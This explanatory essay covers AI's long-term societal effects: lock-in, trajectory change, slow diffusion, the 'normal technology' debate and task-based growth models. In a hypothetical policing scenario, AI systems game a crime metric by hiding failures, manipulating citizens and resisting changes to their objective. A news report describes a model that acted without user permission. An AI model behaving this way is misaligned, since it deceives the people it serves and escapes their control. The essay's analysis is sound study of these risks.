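# How AI may change society over the long term, short of catastrophe

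## What counts as a long-term effect of AI short of catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect people born in later centuries by very different routes. In one scenario, an AI system takes control of armies and data centres within a few months, and people never regain it. In another, no AI system ever disobeys anyone, but over eighty years AI changes who does science, who holds wealth and what people value, and these changes last. Unlike the takeover, the slower change has no particular date or culprit, and people living through it could disagree the whole time about whether it was happening and whether to mind.

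Much of the writing on AI's long-run future concerns takeover and extinction. Economists, political scientists, biologists, philosophers and scholars of culture have written about slower changes, but they share only some of their vocabulary. Several key words also mean different things to different authors, so the definitions come first.

### The basic terms

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, call an impact long-term if it would affect many future generations, not just the present one or the next. They suggest a timescale of about a hundred years, counted from the decision to develop or deploy the technology. The steam engine easily meets this definition, since it made industrialisation possible and people still live with the results.

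A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Clarke and Whittlestone's example is a newly discovered pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people. Existential risk is narrower. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as a threat of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can ever leave. A permanent tyranny can therefore be existential even if nobody dies early. A pandemic that kills 300 million people is a global catastrophe, but it is not existential if the survivors rebuild.

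In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) works towards a definition on which an existential catastrophe removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She says the threshold might be set at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She regards the vagueness of "large fraction" as a virtue because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

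A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the world is at each later time, such as ending all disease. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the world's value at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If a change raises the curve by a fixed amount δv for the remaining duration τ, the benefit is δv × τ, which grows with the length of the future. If progress instead arrives δt years sooner and humanity's end date stays the same, the benefit is roughly δt times the gap between the final level of value and today's, however long the future is. If the end also comes δt years sooner, the world loses δt years at today's level. Ord's method assumes that value can be assigned to particular times and added up, and he grants that it leaves out parts of morality, such as personal freedoms, that may not work that way.

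Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. The standard example is a totalitarian regime with no realistic prospect of falling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a more precise definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature locks in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in in this sense. If the United States or China permanently became the world's dominant power, its institutions might go on changing for centuries, but the outcome of the contest would still have ruled out many possible futures. *Persistent Path-Dependence* acknowledges that this definition does not sharply distinguish lock-in from the ordinary way in which early events influence later ones.

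The usual reason for expecting effects on this scale from AI is that it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which means that much of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Electricity mattered mainly through inventions that used it, such as the lightbulb, the telephone and the washing machine. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early assessment, found that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, met these criteria, though it did not systematically study how many firms had adopted them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI as a whole and predicts that the secondary inventions will matter more than the immediate gains in productivity. The classification makes large effects likely, but it doesn't establish whether they will be good or which of them will last.

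AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the least clearly defined of these terms. The sense that matters most for arguments about work and power is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, so that one system could do the desk work of an accountant, a chemist and a town planner. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) think there is no clear way to measure progress yet, so in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* they propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition.

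As of December 2026, the leading models write software, operate ordinary computer programs on their own and do advanced mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The models' reliability lags behind their abilities. Infobae reports that in September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission.

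Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra the start of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Much of the disagreement is about whether "AGI" includes systems that do well-specified jobs under supervision, or only those that an employer could trust to work alone. The distinction matters a lot for forecasts about wages or institutions, because people will still be employed to oversee a system that needs supervision.

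### Clarke and Whittlestone's survey

Clarke and Whittlestone, both then at Cambridge, reviewed the literature on AI's effects on society and selected those that might matter in the far future. They sorted these into four kinds of possible change: in the chance of a global catastrophe, in the chance of human extinction, in the chance of lock-in, and in some other part of humanity's trajectory. Each kind includes changes in either direction, so an AI system that detects an epidemic early enough to contain it belongs in the first kind because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. They then grouped their findings into five areas.

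| Area | A way AI could help | A way AI could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Software tests huge numbers of hypotheses in parallel and cracks problems too large for human teams, as AlphaFold 2 did with protein folding | Faster biology makes dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, while regulators fall further behind |
| Cooperation and conflict | New tools help rival states make commitments that each can believe, for instance on disarmament | A warning system wrongly reports an imminent attack, and automated forces escalate before anyone steps in |
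| Power and inequality | Faster economic growth lifts poor countries out of poverty | Firms with the most data and computing power build the best products, win customers and so gain more of both |
| Epistemics (how a society forms its beliefs) | Better models of disease and other threats give governments earlier warning | Rival groups all use persuasive AI, and the public splits into camps with no trusted source in common |
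| Values | A "Socratic" assistant exposes bad arguments before a society takes an irreversible decision | AI systems with goals their designers never intended gain more say over the future than people have |

The weakest step in most of these rows is from "AI affects this" to "the effect lasts a century". Clarke and Whittlestone note that if Edison had not invented the lightbulb, somebody else probably would have done so soon after, and it is hard to name any lasting difference that his being first made. The effect of AI bringing forward a scientific discovery may "wash out" in the same way, unless the discovery comes just in time to stop a pandemic or some other one-off disaster. The harm in the power row is more likely to last, because the leading firms' advantage in each round leaves them better equipped for the next. But Clarke and Whittlestone found little analysis of where this process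 ends.

The survey leans pessimistic. It suggests that AI is more likely to worsen conflict than ease it, because money and attention go to the capabilities that make conflict worse. It finds more cause for worry than hope about public knowledge, and a real possibility of more extreme inequality. It does not predict whether the effects on science and values will be good or bad. It also reports difficulty finding anything on how AI might reduce inequality in a lasting way. That gap is a reason to be cautious about its pessimism, since a survey of arguments reflects what researchers choose to write about, and people who study risk write about harms. The survey also dates from 2022, when its example of a research assistant ran on GPT-3, so it offers mechanisms to look for but hardly any measurements of them.

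Two of the four kinds concern catastrophe or extinction, so the survey covers both catastrophic effects and other long-term ones, sometimes within a single area. Under science, for example, it includes both longer lives and engineered plagues. Later reviews also mix the two. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) drew thirteen categories of risk from 86 academic documents. One is "control", which covers AI that acts against human interests. Others are "economy", "power" and "irreversible change", their name for lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships. They took their definition of systemic risk from the European Union's AI Act, which bases it on reach and scale, not duration. They observe that such risks tend to accumulate rather than arrive suddenly, but they set out only to record what the literature contains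 and did not judge how plausible it is.

### Three cases on the boundary

Suppose one government rules the world, nobody can remove it, and its subjects are healthy, well fed and content. This permanent dictatorship is lock-in on any definition. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much better the future would otherwise have been. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a stable world dictatorship could fall anywhere between the worst possible society and the best, depending on what the dictator wants. If this one keeps 40% of the value that humanity's future would otherwise have had, the 60% loss is an existential catastrophe by Greaves's 50% threshold but not by her 90% one.

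The subjects' contentment does not settle the matter. Ord's classification, as summarised on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, includes "desired dystopias", which most or all of their inhabitants want but which lack most of what makes a civilisation valuable. Approval is also suspect in this case because, as Forethought's essay points out, a ruler with advanced enough technology could design new citizens to endorse the regime. Lock-in can also be hard to recognise from inside. In an example that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", only the inner circle knows that the dictatorship is permanent, and everyone else, unable to tell lock-in from a long reign, rationally goes on hoping for its fall.

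A slow fall in cultural variety has no event in it at all, so the language of catastrophic risk barely gets a grip. Yet a small loss that never ends can outweigh a chance of extinction, as an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* brings out. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from this source from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and fix in place more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Write P₀ for the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts and K₀ for the value of the future in that event, with P and K for the same quantities if the government forms. Then

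overall impact = (P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀)

The first term is the gain from lower existential risk, and the second is the effect on the trajectory. If K₀ is 1 and we ignore every other danger, the first term is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the second is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The government therefore makes the future worse by 0.04, even though it eliminates the risk of extinction.

The example assumes that the loss persists "at all future times", but no one has shown this for culture. A fall in variety is a trajectory change only if something prevents variety from recovering. If later generations can invent new styles, faiths and ways of living to replace the ones that vanished, the loss stops growing and the case looks much less serious.

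Mass unemployment that is later reversed poses the opposite difficulty, because it is severe but not long-term. Clarke and Whittlestone list widespread unemployment among the routes to greater inequality. If a third of the world's workers lost their jobs to machines, and new kinds of work and new policies restored employment after twenty years, this would be a disaster for those who lived through it. On a plain reading of the definition it would also be a global catastrophe, because it would seriously damage well-being across the world. But on Ord's curve it is a dip whose area is the same whether humanity lasts another thousand years or another million.

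Twenty years of high unemployment could have long-term effects even if employment later recovers. During those years, families without wages may sell their houses and shares to the owners of the machines, and governments that once depended on taxing wages may come to depend on a few firms. Ownership and political influence may then stay concentrated after people return to work, which the unemployment rate alone would not show.

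### What a framing selects

People often disagree about such cases before they look at any evidence, because they have chosen different framings. A framing specifies a unit of analysis (the thing whose changes are being tracked), a mechanism that drives those changes, and a kind of evidence that could count for or against the account.

One of Clarke and Whittlestone's scenarios supports several framings at once. A city hands policing to AI systems that its engineers have trained to reduce reported crime. Reported crime falls, the city trains fewer officers, and soon it cannot afford to take the work back. Meanwhile, the systems get better at lowering the figure by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens, and they may eventually resist any attempt to change their objective.

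A specialist in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, would study the AI system, explain the change by the gap between reported and actual crime, and look for evidence in tests of how models behave when a high score and the intended result diverge. An economist would study the city as an employer, explain the change by the relative cost of officers and machines, and look at payrolls and prices. A political scientist might study the police force as an institution, explain the change by the loss of citizens' complaints, and look at the record of earlier bureaucracies.

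All of them could be right about the same city, but they disagree about remedies. Suppose the engineers find a way to train the systems on actual crime. Clarke and Whittlestone think this would avert the catastrophic failure, and the alignment specialist would then consider the problem solved. But the city would still have no trained officers, and its residents would have less influence over a police force that no longer needs them as staff. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less, start from these remaining problems.

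## Why might AI take decades to change society?

How soon a real city could lose its trained police officers depends on how fast AI spreads from developers' laboratories into ordinary work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will take decades across most of the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't mean that AI is minor. They are arguing against people who treat AI as something like a separate species that will soon be superintelligent (far more capable than humans). Narayanan repeated the estimate of decades a year later in the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

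Slow changes can still last. Factories took about forty years to make good use of electric motors, but they never went back to steam. If AI spreads slowly, its lasting effects will depend on many decisions by firms, courts, schools and voters who have already seen the technology at work. If it spreads in two or three years, a few developers and governments will settle much of the outcome before anyone else has time to react.

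### Why a better model changes little by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes society into stages that run at different speeds. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. In diffusion, people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law: a developer creates a better language model (invention), a company uses it to power a legal research tool (innovation), and law firms widely adopt the tool (diffusion). Benefits and harms come mostly when people use the products.

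In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of whole organisations, with a separate measure and set of obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users | A capable model may still be unreliable |
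| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each customer | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

A high benchmark score is therefore evidence only about invention. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practising law is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the easiest tasks to measure are the least like professional work, so people who follow benchmarks tend to overestimate AI's practical effects.

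The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That loop took over two decades because each round had to be safe before the developers could run a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever AI has to learn things that nobody has written down. To improve on current medicine or economic policy, an AI system will probably need experiments on people, and societies won't let developers scale those up quickly.

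Their evidence on safety comes from about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the medical software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also add their own requirements.

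Adaptation takes longest, because no user can do it alone. Narayanan gave business software as an example in an interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, published in 2025. Companies that sell this software now build one product and make thousands of clients adjust to it. If AI could write complex software from a short description, developers could instead build a different version for each client, or even each team. Narayanan thinks that change will take decades, largely regardless of how fast the models improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

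### A description, a prediction and a prescription

In the essay, "AI is normal technology" means three things. As a description, it means that today's AI is a tool under human control, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind doesn't help explain its effects on society. As a prediction, it means that transformation will take decades and that people will stay in charge, spending more and more of their work telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Narayanan and Kapoor present this prediction as the median outcome but give no probabilities. As a prescription, it means that governments and firms should treat AI like other powerful technologies, without drastic intervention.

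A reader could accept the description but reject the prediction by arguing that today's models are tools and those of 2030 won't be. The prediction is harder to separate from the prescription, and the guide describes the thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction". *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic but uncommitted analysis, reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and the choice is that people will stay cautious and keep humans supervising AI. If hospitals abandoned that caution and AI took over diagnosis within five years, critics would call the forecast wrong, while Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the hospitals had ignored their advice.

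### Forty years from the motor to the productive factory

Factory electrification is the main historical support for the argument. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners arranged the machines around the shaft, with little regard for the order of the work. They built factories several storeys high, partly to keep the shafts short. The whole system had to run even if only a few machines were in use.

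Electric motors became available in the 1880s. Many owners who bought one put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, the belts and the building. This saved some fuel, but materials still travelled the same awkward route between machines. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine a small motor of its own. Machines could then stand in the order the work was done, in single-storey buildings with better light and fewer belts. A worker could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. To get these benefits, a firm needed a new building, a new layout, and managers and workers who knew how to use both.

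According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

An office that uses a chatbot to draft contracts, but sends each draft through the same five approvals as before, is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The comparison is weaker on cost, because part of the forty-year delay came from owners who sensibly waited for expensive old buildings to wear out, and a law firm can start using a chatbot without replacing its building. But habits, contracts and liability rules don't have to be replaced after a certain number of years, so it isn't obvious that offices will adapt faster than factories did.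 The history supports the claim that the big gains come only after reorganisation, but it isn't enough to predict how many years that will take with AI.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Consumers took up AI quickly. According to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and passed 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's figure at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

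Use at work was much more modest. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures count a company where a single clerk uses AI the same as one that has rebuilt itself around it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% said they used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit to any degree, a share no higher than before.

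The surveys cover different populations, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Still, the closer a measure comes to reorganised work, rather than just trying a product, the less change it shows. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same pattern in a survey from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's main comparison was with personal computers, which had reached just 20% of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a computer was expensive and that its owners may have used it for many more hours. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that smartphones and social media are better comparisons, and that such surveys miss the business systems that call AI models directly.

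Some of the evidence in the 2025 guide is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor mocked a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, noting that growth had slowed and the number of users had apparently only doubled a year later. That number has since risen about sixfold. Their point about depth of use has held up better. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users chose them on a given day.

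Software is the clearest exception to slow diffusion. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI seemed to have had a modest effect on real-world software engineering. *AI is not normal technology* reports that a year later, engineers at some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Programmers can test a model's output within minutes, their work is already digital, and few regulators restrict it. The exception therefore fits the theory about what slows diffusion, and it suggests that where those obstacles are weak, the delay is a few years rather than decades.

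These figures don't settle how fast the rest of the economy will change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that people who expect rapid diffusion point to electricity, which also produced no measurable gain for decades. They argue that, given this history, we should expect weak early returns even from a technology that later proves transformative. Flat profits in 2026 are compatible with both rapid and slow diffusion, but a steep rise in the share of firms reporting higher profits over the next two or three years would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion.

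### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted what AI would be able to do, and these predictions are easier to check. They think AI far surpasses people at chess because chess rewards computation. In many other tasks, they argue, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and skilled people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The forecasting prediction applied particularly to humans who worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

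The forecasting prediction will probably be proved wrong within a year or two. *AI is not normal technology* cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which language models had overtaken the median member of the public and trailed "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record, by about 20%. The institute's straight-line projection was that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. *The AI superforecasters are here*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that some developers of AI forecasters were already making large profits on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A market price pools the judgement of many people with money at stake, which makes it harder to beat than most individuals. But traders can also profit by reacting faster to news or by betting on sport, so these profits are only partial evidence against the prediction,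 which was about geopolitics and teams with tools.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The study is a fair test in some respects. Its humans were experts, whereas in an earlier experiment that critics of the essay often cite, GPT-4 debated ordinary members of the public. It measured what people did with their money as well as what they said they believed. But giving to a good cause isn't clearly against the donor's interest, because donors may be glad they gave even though they have less money. A closer test would compare AI with practised fraudsters at getting people to hand over their savings or passwords, and would let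 the fraudsters work as a team.

*AI is not normal technology* cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots, which are closer to the prediction's wording. But these cases include no human persuader for comparison, and it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed, so the exact prediction has not yet been disproved. The evidence against the reasoning behind it is stronger, because a system beat professional canvassers by a factor of nearly three, which should not have happened if the best human persuaders were already near the limit.

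### Could AI speed up its own spread?

Scott Alexander and co-authors at the AI Futures Project, who also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They think the essay focused on the most cautious institutions, when the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training sessions before it could install a sepsis detector, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. In a survey they cite, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Errors haven't stopped people from using AI either. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking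 it factual questions.

The guide answers that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how long they use it and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Much of the other medical use was for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. The gap between 12% and 76% is a reason not to rely heavily on any single adoption survey. The guide concedes that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

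A stronger version of the objection is that a sufficiently capable AI might solve the problems of its own deployment. Firms had to reorganise around earlier technologies, but such an AI might learn a firm's ways on the job, as a new employee does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Lab vs. Life* adds that competition could speed up adoption, if start-ups or lightly regulated countries adopted AI early and drove more careful rivals out of business.

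Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. Even an AI as capable as a brilliant employee can't approve a drug or rewrite liability law. They also find that AI often speeds up steps that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them fast. In legal services, they argue, competition turns higher productivity into an arms race in which each side produces more and society gains little. These arguments are persuasive for medicine, law and government, but less so for new firms that design their operations around AI from the start.

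The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn in the real world. Alexander and his co-authors point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data. Future systems may learn much more efficiently. But regulators and insurers would still want proof that a car rarely kills anyone, and evidence about rare accidents builds up only as fast as cars cover miles.

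Alexander and his co-authors describe a scenario that doesn't require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. The adopters that matter most in it are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies use their own models to build much better ones, Alexander and his co-authors expect the better models to help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

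### Slow and still not normal

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption may be slow but argues that this would not make AI normal. It attributes slow adoption to institutions, and argues that while earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their intentions, AI can do the thinking and the acting. Even a fifty-year transition could therefore be unlike any before it. A post on the EA Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, makes the same point, citing an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The post questions whether anyone would call such a system normal.

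Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal. They left the "a" out of the title "AI as Normal Technology" on purpose, and mean only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They add that many readers then find the thesis almost tautological. This reading avoids the objection, but a claim that nearly everyone accepts can't do much to settle whether machines will one day run companies.

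Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, also objects to the word "normal". In a talk on 23 November 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she argued that calling AI normal fits it into a familiar story in which science and technology always lead to progress. People who predict doom and people who promise abundance both tell the public that it has no choice, and she thinks calling AI normal implies the same thing more subtly. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* describes how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America. On his account, engineers were not neutral agents of progress, because they could not work without the support of those in power.

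Watters is partly unfair to the essay, which rejects the idea that technology determines its own course and argues that people and institutions can shape how AI spreads. The guide also grants that people may have good reasons for not using AI. But her criticism fits some of the advice. In his slides, Narayanan urges governments to "promote diffusion, not innovation", and to invest in training, data and energy so that AI can spread. That leaves schools and offices rather little choice about whether to adopt AI, though plenty about how.

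### The exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more guarded about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. In the 2025 interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that its arrival would follow the usual pattern. The guide, published soon afterwards, repeated this in its main text but conceded in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement was achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul on 9 July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

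This brings him closer to his critics than the titles of their essays suggest, since both sides now agree that self-improving AI could change the timeline. They still disagree about how likely it is and whether it would look like a discontinuity. Alexander and his co-authors don't expect one. In their model progress speeds up smoothly, and they compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still unsuitable for skiing. If they are right, someone waiting for a sudden break could wait too long. Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests of AI agents gave them little sense of urgency. Their August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, drew on what they called early evidence from two case studies.

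Narayanan also said in Seoul that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if AI systems learned to improve themselves and one designed a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to recruit patients for a trial and wait to see who survived. Economists call a step like this a weak link, and the growth in their models depends heavily on how many such steps remain.

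## How much could AI raise economic growth?

If AI speeds up the design of a cancer drug but not the trial, patients get the drug slightly sooner and the economy gains slightly more. Economists apply the same reasoning to whole countries, treating national output as the joint result of many tasks.

They also have a historical reason for caution. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time, but none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times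 the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has risen far less.

These inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, a possibility Jones calls pessimistic. If so, AI could account for much of the growth of the next fifty years without lifting the rate above 2%. But even small changes in the rate would matter over a century. At 2% a year, incomes rise about sevenfold in a hundred years, and at 3% they rise nineteenfold.

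### Why free software would add so little

A task model starts from the amount that a country produces of each task, such as writing software, driving lorries or teaching kindergarten. If Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i, the standard formula is

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight αᵢ reflects the importance of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is above one, a country can do without one task by doing more of the others. If σ is below one, every task is essential, so a country with unlimited software but no lorry drivers would produce nothing. With the usual number of drivers, it would still produce only a finite amount.

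At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ, which has the same form as adding up the time taken by each leg of a trip. If a four-hour trip consists of two hours by train and two by car, even an instantaneous train would only halve the total time.

Now suppose that some tasks become free, so that the country can have unlimited amounts of them, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Call the share of national income that the free tasks used to earn s. In a competitive economy, a task's share of income equals its share of the sum in the formula. Because σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the free tasks shrink to zero as their output grows without limit. That leaves 1 − s of the old sum, and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

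new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Doing the same for half of all tasks, measured by income, would double output, and doing it for 90% would multiply output by ten. Going from 90% to 99% would multiply it by ten again.

| Share of income that becomes free | Output multiplies by, at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.2 |
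|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.009 | 1.005 |
| One third | 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from different assumptions about σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs. In one of Jones's examples, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, worth half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%, which corresponds to σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, the same change would double output.

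Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use σ = 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital (machines, buildings and software). One review of these studies puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits, because firms replace labour partly by automating new tasks, whereas σ describes a fixed set of tasks. They also note that the share of total income earned by owners of computers and other information technology rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. If σ were above one, falling prices would have led people to buy so much more computing that this share rose. The evidence that σ is below one is fairly good, but it doesn't show whether σ is nearer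 0.2 or 0.5.

The formula also leaves out what happens to the displaced workers. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each earn a third of national income, and AI makes cognitive work free. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. Output would then rise by 48% at σ = 0.3, instead of the 19% the formula gives, and by 100% at σ = 0.5, instead of 50%. Few accountants could become electricians that easily, so the true gain would probably fall between the two figures.

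All of these are one-time gains. A doubling of output spread over twenty years adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, and then the extra growth stops. Growth stays high only if machines keep taking over new tasks.

### Using ChatGPT to date seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. In their model, people and machines can each do any task, but their productivities differ and change over time. A firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the firm gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people. For example, a farmer who replaced a threshing crew with a combine harvester as soon as it broke even would have saved nothing that year, but a great deal over the next thirty years as combines improved.

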